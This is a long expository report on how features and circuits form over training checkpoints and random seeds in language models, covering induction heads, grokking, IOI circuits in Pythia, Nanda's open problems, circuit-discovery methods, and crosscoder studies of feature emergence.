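# Tracing how features and circuits form across training checkpoints and random seeds

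## The questions Nanda posed and the models for studying them

A language model's weights are random numbers when training begins. An optimiser works through text in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word slightly better. Each update is called a step. After about a hundred thousand steps, the model can answer questions and continue a story, using internal mechanisms that nobody designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer those mechanisms. Most of them study how a finished model works. A smaller group studies how the mechanisms formed, and whether the same ones would have formed if training had started from different random weights.

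Ordinary model releases contain only the final weights, so they are of little use for this. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. With many checkpoints from a run, a researcher can repeat the same analysis at step 1,000 and at step 100,000. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and often the order of the training text. Researchers can compare runs with different seeds to see how much a result depends on those choices.

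Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked at Anthropic and later joined DeepMind, turned these questions into a set of exercises in his sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He wrote it mainly for newcomers and graded each problem from A, which a beginner might finish within two weeks, to D, an ambitious idea that still needs scoping. In July 2024 he added a note saying that the sequence was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems. As an example of what it lacked, he cited the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have continued to work on several of the training questions, some as recently as 2026.

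### Heads, features and circuits

The models here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so the list holds the sum of what the earlier layers have computed. Some of this output comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the rest comes from MLP layers, which process each token separately. The model converts the final sum at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

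A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the model's activations. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

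*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated into the residual stream at that position. Induction heads, described below, supply the same signal in another way. At the final token, S-inhibition heads read the signal and reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. GPT-2 small also has backup name-mover heads, which do little until someone disables the regular ones and then take over much of their work. Measuring the name movers' importance by deleting them therefore underestimates it.

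### The two results behind the list

An induction head continues repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the passage and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing the current token with each of them, but the token B alone doesn't indicate that A came before it. The induction head therefore relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token before it. The induction head can then find a position whose preceding token matches the current one. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit because it has no earlier layer for the previous-token head.

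*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which Nanda co-wrote, followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss, or prediction error, is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed flat. Induction heads formed in the same window, and a visible bump appeared in the loss curve. The bump reflects a large effect, since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens and most single abilities would leave no mark on it.

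The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strong only for small models. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they otherwise lacked. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Except in the experiments with a different dataset, all their models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the data may explain some of the shared timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) have since also found that loss falls as the circuit forms, in small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

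The other result concerns grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and then, much later, quite suddenly starts to get unseen ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The model soon fitted those pairs perfectly but failed on the rest until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs).

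They then reverse-engineered the finished model. It turns each number into an angle, with a frequency w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines the angles with school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which peaks when c is the correct sum. The main model used five frequencies w, and adding the five waves gives the correct answer a clearly higher score than the others.

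Knowing the algorithm gave them two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are missing; it hurts a model that relies on the trigonometry and barely touches one that has memorised. Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (to epoch 1,400): training loss and excluded loss both fall, and the five frequencies play no part.
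- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): excluded loss climbs and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): weight decay, a penalty on large weights, strips out the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly drops.

The circuit had thus been growing for thousands of epochs before the test score moved. Both measures depend on frequencies read off the final model, so researchers can use them to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict when it will come. Progress measures are still typically derived from the completed mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

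### The problems

The problems on Nanda's list that are relevant to this report concern the formation of induction circuits, sudden changes in language models, and agreement between runs. The list also includes problems on grokking in toy tasks and on fine-tuning.

Problems 5.9 to 5.13 are about whether the starting weights already determine which heads will become an induction circuit. One suggested experiment (5.9) is to train four models, initialise a new model with the heads from each that least resemble induction heads, and see whether the circuit still forms. Another (5.11) is to delete, at the start of training, the parameters that would form an important circuit by the end, and measure the delay. Problem 5.12 is to find a progress measure that predicts when a previous-token head and an induction head will start working together. Problem 5.13 is to find out whether one can tell at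 initialisation which pair will do so first, and whether that pair would still be first if transplanted into another random model.

Problem 5.10 starts from an oddity in Nanda's own toy models. Models of the same depth share their initial weights and data order, but many of their induction heads are in different places. However, head 6 of layer 1 is an induction head in every two-layer model, and head 3 of layer 2 is one in every three-layer model (counting layers from zero). Nanda did not know why. *Analysing Training Dynamics*, a public tracker for the list, shows no work on this or any other problem, so it is poor evidence that nobody has tried this one. Its problem numbers are one higher than Nanda's from 5.18 onwards.

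Problems 5.21 to 5.31 involve looking for phase transitions in language models, which are sudden changes in a behaviour or component during training. The easiest is to reproduce the induction-head result in other models with public checkpoints (5.21). The next two are to check whether individual neurons appear suddenly (5.22) and to look for turning points in the loss on single tokens that don't show in the average loss (5.23). Problems 5.25 to 5.27 cover IOI, first as a behaviour and then head by head, though Nanda warns that it may show no phase transition. The later problems cover sorting words, matching brackets, translation and benchmark questions.

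Nanda expected most circuits to form in sudden transitions, and the loss curve to look smooth only because each circuit contributes so little to it. Problem 5.31, graded D, extends the idea to scaling laws, where the regular improvement of models with size and data might be the average of many tiny jumps. His two motivating results give mixed support for sudden formation, because the induction circuit formed abruptly but the modular-addition circuit grew slowly and only the test score jumped. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that abilities tend to appear after similar numbers of training tokens in models of different sizes.

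Path dependence is the degree to which small differences between runs, such as the seed, lead to different final models. In Problems 5.32 and 5.33, Nanda asks how closely outputs match between models that differ only in seed, on ordinary text and on tasks like IOI. Problem 5.34 is whether these models implement IOI in the same way, which is harder to answer because two models can both output "Mary" using different attention heads. Problem 5.35 is whether a small model can do anything that a larger one cannot. The last two, 5.36 and 5.37, concern Git Re-Basin, a technique for merging the weights of two separately trained networks. Nanda predicted that it would fail on modular addition because different runs learn different frequencies.

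Nanda guessed that language models would learn circuits at about the same rate across all seeds, with some noise, and so would agree on easy text and differ on hard text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later reported that training was largely consistent across seeds, with two outliers among fifty runs.

Nanda doubted that any of this is necessary for understanding a finished model, which was his own priority. He thought models were hard enough to analyse without a time dimension, and worried that shallow insights into training might help people build better models faster without making them easier to understand. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he described the core of the field as understanding a single checkpoint, and said that in the grokking work the story of training "just fell out" once he understood the final network. But he also argued that a model may contain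 "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and remained after a later algorithm replaced them. Such parts would be hard to explain from the final weights alone. Nanda knew of no concrete example at the time, but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

### The models

| Suite | Make-up | What comparisons can isolate | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's toy models | One to four layers, several architectures; about 200 checkpoints each | Architecture, with initial weights and data order fixed at each depth | The effect of the seed |
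| Stanford CRFM GPT-2 | Five seeds at each of two sizes; about 600 checkpoints each | The effect of the seed as a whole | Which random choice made the difference |
| Pythia | One run per size and dataset version, up to 12 billion parameters; 154 checkpoints each | Scale, with the data and its order fixed | The effect of the seed |
| PolyPythias | Ten seeds at each of five sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters; 154 checkpoints each | The effect of the seed, and whether it changes with size | Initial weights from batch make-up, except at 160 million |

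The toy models take the least compute to study, but they aren't enough to settle the puzzle they gave rise to. When two of them share a head, its position may come from their common starting weights or their common data, and the suite has no second seed to check which.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) released its ten models together with Mistral, its code for training language models. The ten suit problems 5.32 to 5.34 because, as Nanda notes, models of the same size differ only in their seed. They also cover early training well. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used their checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 20, 40 and so on, up to 400,000.

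Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. The induction-head window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. A change that looks sudden at this spacing may have taken hundreds of steps. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, ran into this limit while studying a period early in training when the model does worse than chance on IOI. They retrained the 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000.

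PolyPythias adds nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes. In these runs, the seed sets both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences, not just a different ordering of the same ones. If two runs differ, we can't tell whether the initial weights or the data caused it. The exception is the 160-million-parameter size, which has three extra runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*.

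Pythia Paths, an unsigned set of notes on the suite, reports that until late February 2026 the available original models at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, had been trained on a version of the corpus with duplicate documents removed, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard version. If so, older comparisons between the original run and the other seeds at those sizes reflect a difference in data as well as seed.

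### Nanda's advice on method

Nanda's main advice is to understand the final model before studying its checkpoints, since the finished circuit shows what to look for. A quick look at training can still help show which parts matter. People who train their own models should save more checkpoints early, on a roughly exponential schedule, because more tends to happen in the first steps. They should record the seed so they can repeat the run and take extra checkpoints later, and they should train several seeds to check their results.

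Nanda's warning about graphs applies to nearly every claim of a phase transition. Suppose the probability of "Mary" in the IOI sentence rises steadily from 45% to 55% over ten thousand steps, with the remainder on "John". The loss falls gradually, but accuracy on that sentence, which measures only whether the correct name is the more likely one, jumps from 0% to 100% at a single step. A logarithmic time axis can also make a change look sharper than a linear one. Nanda did not think there was one correct choice, and he recommended plotting both kinds of metric on both kinds of axis. In his view, a jump that appears only in accuracy is less compelling but still informative.

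## Following a circuit through the checkpoints of a training run

*Interpretability in the Wild* analyzed one fully trained model largely by hand, which is too slow to repeat for 154 checkpoints. Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues automated most of the work in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the first large study of this kind. They looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

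### From a task to a circuit

The procedure starts with a task and a score for it. The score is continuous because accuracy can jump while the model changes only gradually. Tigges and colleagues used four tasks. For IOI and for choosing "he" or "she" after a name, the score is the difference between two words' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For subject-verb agreement and for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the score is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version that has a different answer. In the corrupted IOI prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John".

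The next step is to score the model's edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Activation patching tests an edge directly. It runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from the twin prompt, and measures how far the task score falls. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one takes a great many runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. For each edge, it multiplies the change in activation between the two prompts by the slope of the loss at the receiving component's input. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges combined. The backward pass is the computation that training uses to get slopes.

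A slope at a single point can mislead. If the loss is flat at the original prompt but steep a little way off, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though corrupting it would do real damage. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The score of the edge from component u to component v is

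(z′ − z) × average over k = 1, …, m of the slope of L with respect to v's input, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here z and z′ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, x and x′ are those prompts as the lists of numbers that enter the model, and L is the loss. Five blends (m = 5) were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits built from direct patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

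Tigges and colleagues then added edges greedily by absolute score. They kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. Anyone repeating this should state whether recovery is measured from zero or from the corrupted score, as Hanna and colleagues measure it. For example, suppose the model favours "Mary" by 4 logits on the original prompt and "John" by 4 on the corrupted twin. An 80% threshold is then 3.2 logits in favour of "Mary" if measured from zero, but 2.4 if measured from the corrupted score of −4.

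### Testing whether the algorithm survives

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for known roles. The induction score uses a repeated random sequence and measures a head's average attention to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. For name-movers, they passed a name through the head's output weights and counted how often the name was among the top five output tokens. This simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name, so a high score doesn't show that the head attends to it in a real sentence.

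They also looked for successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", and copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model strongly predicts. Copy suppression hurts IOI performance in GPT-2 small, where it lowers the probability of the correct name, but helps in Pythia, where it lowers the probability of the repeated name.

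The main test uses path patching, which corrupts one head's output, lets the change travel only through chosen receivers, and measures the effect on the answer. At each checkpoint, they calculated three ratios:

- the direct effect of name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the output, as a share of all heads' direct effect;
- the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name-movers, as a share of the effect of all heads on the name-movers;
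- the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads, again as a share of the total.

If an unfamiliar mechanism took over one of these steps, that step's ratio would fall. The test is fairly lenient, though, because the researchers reassign roles at each checkpoint, and a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count towards the third ratio. A steady ratio means that heads of the right broad type still perform much of the step, but they may do it differently than before.

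A separate measure, Jaccard similarity, tracks which components belong to the circuit. It is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a circuit has heads A, B, C and D at step 10,000 and heads C, D, E and F at step 50,000, the two versions share two of six heads, so the similarity is 0.33, even though half the original heads remain. If the circuit had instead kept all four heads and gained four more, the similarity would be 0.5. Because growth alone can lower the similarity, it makes sense to report circuit size too. High overlap also isn't evidence of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with known circuits, but the EAP circuits were less faithful.

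### What changed in Pythia

Induction heads appeared in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 950. Name-mover heads followed at 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 950 to 3,800), and IOI performance rose at the same time or just afterwards. Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, so the exact order of events is uncertain. Above a certain size, bigger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. On IOI, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the same pace as Pythia-160m.

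Some heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, head (4,6), meaning head 6 of layer 4, became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens (step 1,900) and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion (step 14,300), but the model's performance held steady. Late in training, the main successor head, (5,9), weakened just as (11,0) grew stronger. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might be involved, as with GPT-2 small's backup name-movers, but left the mechanism to future work.

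Throughout this turnover, the three ratios for IOI stayed fairly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is decent evidence that the broad algorithm persists even as the heads that carry it out change.

Head (4,6) is a less clear example of replacement than it looks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces the study's list of IOI heads in Pythia-160m. The list has S-inhibition heads in layers 6 and 7 and name-movers in layers 8 to 10. It doesn't include head (4,6), which is too early in the network to receive input from those S-inhibition heads. Either earlier heads steered it, or it copied names without taking part in the three-step algorithm, in which case losing it would have mattered less.

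Circuit membership was more stable in larger models. Circuits tended to move gradually towards their final form, although the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern. Larger models had larger circuits on average, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. That comparison included at most six models, so the lower correlations are weak evidence.

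The study is also limited to tasks simple enough for small models, and harder tasks might allow more than one algorithm. The IOI results are based on 70 prompts, though Tigges and colleagues say larger sets made little difference. All the models come from one family with a shared training setup.

The method also reveals little before a model can do the task, because there is hardly any performance to recover. Yet models can go through a stage in that period that would be hard to guess from the finished circuit. Early in training, Pythia models favour the repeated name in IOI. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya, 2026) traced part of this error to heads that write the repeated name to the output. Giving such heads their end-of-training weights, while leaving the rest of the early model unchanged, produced 35 to 68% of the model's eventual improvement.

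### Replacement in other tasks and models

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a similar turnover in the attention heads used for subject-verb agreement. They studied Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m on phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The models had learned agreement by step 2,000, under 2% of the way through training, but no model had the same three leading heads then as at the end.

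In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's number to the position before the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The neurons (single units in the MLP layers) that supplied the information lasted longer. At step 18,000, 21 neurons at the subject's position were enough to account for half of the effect, and 18 of them were still in the equivalent set at the end of training. Many neurons gradually switched from feeding one of the old heads to feeding the new one. This suggests how a model can replace a head without losing the ability, since much of the circuit stays in place and connects to a different head.

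The number of neurons needed also fell in most runs, whereas Tigges and colleagues saw no consistent trend in circuit size. They counted whole heads and MLP layers, so they could not have detected a drop in the number of neurons needed within a layer.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in Pythia 1B and two models from another family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In each model, the first induction circuit had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final one. These circuits contain just a few heads, so adding or removing one changes the similarity a lot. In OLMo, the difference came entirely from heads joining the circuit. The study used only one training run per model.

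Xu's more useful contribution was to remove the fading heads and test whether they still mattered. In Pythia 1B, removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect by the end of training. They had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token. In OLMoE, one strong induction head began attending to earlier copies of the current token instead, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end. Its role within the circuit had changed, but someone relying on induction scores alone would have concluded that it was no longer part of the circuit.

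Late changes in the training recipe may be more disruptive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through its main training and a short final stage with curated data and a falling learning rate. The IOI circuit's necessity score, which reflects how much the task depends on the circuit, was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. After the final stage, it fell to between 9 and 13%. The model may have changed its method or just gained spare components. Either way, a circuit found at one stage of training may not explain the next. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) takes a different approach with Pythia-160m, searching each checkpoint for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer.

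### Do circuits appear suddenly?

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested a version of Nanda's prediction of sudden formation on ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They used four tasks, each with one prompt: copying a string, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and IOI. They defined emergence as the first training step at which the correct token is the model's most likely prediction. They estimated this step as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

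On the copying prompt, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add numbers and tested on longer ones can split by seed into a high-performing group and a low-performing group. Someone who trains one model per size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise with scale, depending on the seeds.

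To find out what changes at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. This changed which positions the heads attended to, but the information they copied still came from the earlier model. The researchers excluded heads that were becoming attention sinks, then chose the 16 whose patterns helped most. Patching all 16 together recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model could already do most of the processing once its heads attended to the right positions. But they chose and tested the heads on the same prompt, so the effect might be weaker on new prompts. Dahiya used separate prompts for selection and testing.

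An experiment on artificial data supports the same explanation. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped when heads learned to attend to the right three positions for a given output. When they pushed attention towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part seems to be finding where to attend.

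At least part of the suddenness comes from measuring with a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to solve different prompts for the same task emerges at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. When they tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter runs, only seven of the ten runs solved them all. The heads that mattered also varied between prompts, with an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

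Counting only the model's top choice as correct can also make a circuit appear to form later. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared several measures of induction during training and found that accuracy rose slightly later than the others. The correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second without changing accuracy.

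The criterion can also affect whether an ability appears to be present. Baherwani and colleagues report that IOI is often missing in most seeds even at about the size of GPT-2 small, while Tigges and colleagues found a working IOI circuit in Pythia-160m. Baherwani and colleagues require "Mary" to score higher than every other token, including plausible continuations like "the", whereas Tigges and colleagues require it only to score higher than "John".

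Still, the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, jumped as well. That is better evidence of a real change than accuracy alone, but probability can also make a steady change look sudden. If the logit difference between the correct word and one alternative rises steadily from −5 to 5, the probability of the correct word stays below 12% for the first 30% of that time, then climbs to 88% over the next 40%. A plot of the logit difference would show a straight line. Pythia's widely spaced checkpoints also make changes look more sudden. Single prompts and the top-choice rule probably exaggerate how sharply a whole ability appears, but the attention experiments make it hard to attribute the entire effect to measurement.

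### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads follow a more regular schedule. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes B (sequences per step) and context lengths C (tokens per sequence). They dated formation to the point where the best head's induction score starts to climb. The number of steps this takes is approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

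Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before induction heads form by about 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35%. Each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by 55% and 30% respectively. Model size made no significant difference. This would explain why they form at similar times in all the Pythia models, which share a batch size and context length.

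Aoyama and colleagues ran six of their configurations with three seeds each, and the timing barely changed, whereas the times that Baherwani and colleagues found for copying a string were scattered. Induction may be more regular because ordinary text contains so many repeated pairs of tokens. When Aoyama and colleagues controlled the repetition of token pairs AB in artificial text, how reliably B followed A the second time mattered more than how often A recurred. If B followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the repeats were. The formula therefore applies to ordinary text, but not to all data.

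The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the formula's precision. Tokens are steps multiplied by batch size and context length, so both counts rise with those settings even if the formula is inaccurate. The counts also span a huge range, so a prediction can be off by a factor of two and barely lower the correlation. For Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens. Some of the gap may arise because the formula estimates when the rise starts.

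This is a partial answer to Nanda's Problem 5.12, the search for a progress measure that predicts the induction circuit. The formula can be used before training begins to estimate when the circuit will form, but it doesn't identify the heads or track their progress.

Xu used a measure closer to what Nanda had in mind, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across prompts. In one Pythia 1B head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens. The head's induction score was still negligible at 1.1 billion tokens and high at the next measurement, at 6.3 billion. In all ten heads that Xu sampled from the final circuits, the ratio rose no later than the induction score. But Xu picked those heads knowing what they would become, and the ratio also rises in heads that end up doing something else. A rising ratio could be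 an early sign that a head is specialising, but it can't yet be used to predict which heads will form the circuit.

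## Following features through training and matching them across seeds

An attention head keeps its place in the network throughout training, so a researcher can check what head (4,6) does at step 2,000 and again at step 20,000. A feature has no fixed place, because its direction usually involves many neurons and can turn as the weights change.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the model's activations at one token into a long list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature, and the set of these directions is called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each active feature's direction by that feature's activation and adding up the results.

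### Why separate dictionaries are hard to compare

If we train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, we have to match the features afterwards, because their order in each dictionary is arbitrary. Feature 500 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 500 at the next. Each autoencoder's random starting weights also come from a seed separate from the language model's, and this seed affects the result even if the model stays the same.

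Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary's features depend on its random seed. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of the fully trained Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the dictionary's seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

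Only 42% of features were shared across seeds, and only 30% for larger dictionaries on Meta's Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so they can't all be noise.

If two dictionaries for the same checkpoint differ this much, a feature with no match at the next checkpoint may still be in the model. Good matches can also be misleading. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but all the dictionaries started from the same seed, which Paulo and Belrose think probably explains some of the team's success.

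### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for many checkpoints. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and train the crosscoder on all the activations together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, write it as

f(x) = σ( Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b )

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

Here aₜ(x) is the activation vector of checkpoint t at token x, and âₜ(x) is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights Eₜ and decoder weights Dₜ, while b and cₜ are learned constants. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. All checkpoints share the list of feature activations f(x), so feature 500 is the same feature at every step. Its direction can differ between checkpoints because each has its own decoder.

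Training minimises

L(x) = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω( fᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢₜ‖ )

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Here dᵢₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, ‖dᵢₜ‖ is its length, Ω is an increasing function, and λ is the penalty's weight.

The length ‖dᵢₜ‖, called the decoder norm, serves as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature fires with a value of 2 on some token, and its direction has length 1.5 at step 10,000 and 0 at step 500. It adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction at step 10,000 and nothing at step 500. If the model does not represent the property at step 500, a nonzero length there would add error and raise the penalty, so training shrinks the length toward 0.

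Ge and colleagues tested this reading by training a linear classifier for each feature and checkpoint to predict whether the feature fires, using only that checkpoint's activations. The classifiers made fewer errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.867. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how clearly a checkpoint represents the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that property.

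The sizes of norms can't be compared directly between features, because doubling a feature's activations and halving its norms at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Only the shape of a feature's norm curve over training is meaningful. That shape also depends on scaling, because Ge and colleagues rescale all checkpoints to the same average activation size. In a GPT-2 model, large position signals dominated the early activations and made the other features present at that stage look weaker.

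### When features form

Ge and colleagues applied the method to one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others, called emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Feature directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, so that a feature's direction afterward was almost at right angles to its direction before. After that they rotated slowly. Pythia's checkpoint spacing may make the turn look sharper than it was.

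The time from first appearance to peak varied widely. Some features appear suddenly and others grow gradually, which addresses for features what Nanda asked about individual neurons in Problem 5.22, whether they appear suddenly. Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, since a feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%.

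More complex features had a weak tendency to form later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between a feature's rating and the time of its peak strength was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The overall pattern held in two more Pythia-160M runs with different model seeds and in one of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. It also held in most middle layers of Pythia-160M, although most features in the first two layers were there from the start. These checks used a separate crosscoder for each model, so they show that features form on a similar schedule across seeds, but not that the models learn the same features.

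### The late induction features

In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found features that respond to the previous token at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, but induction features mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000. This seems to conflict with the circuit studies, because induction heads appear in Pythia near step 1,000.

The two findings concern different things. Ge and colleagues searched each feature's 20 strongest examples for repeated token pairs AB where the feature fires on A in the repeat but not in the first appearance. A feature counted only if this happened at least 20 times across those examples. An induction head could already be working long before any feature is specialised enough to pass that test. For example, its output might strengthen a general feature for predicting B that also fires when nothing has been repeated. The crosscoder also covers only one layer, so it can't detect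 what heads in later layers write.

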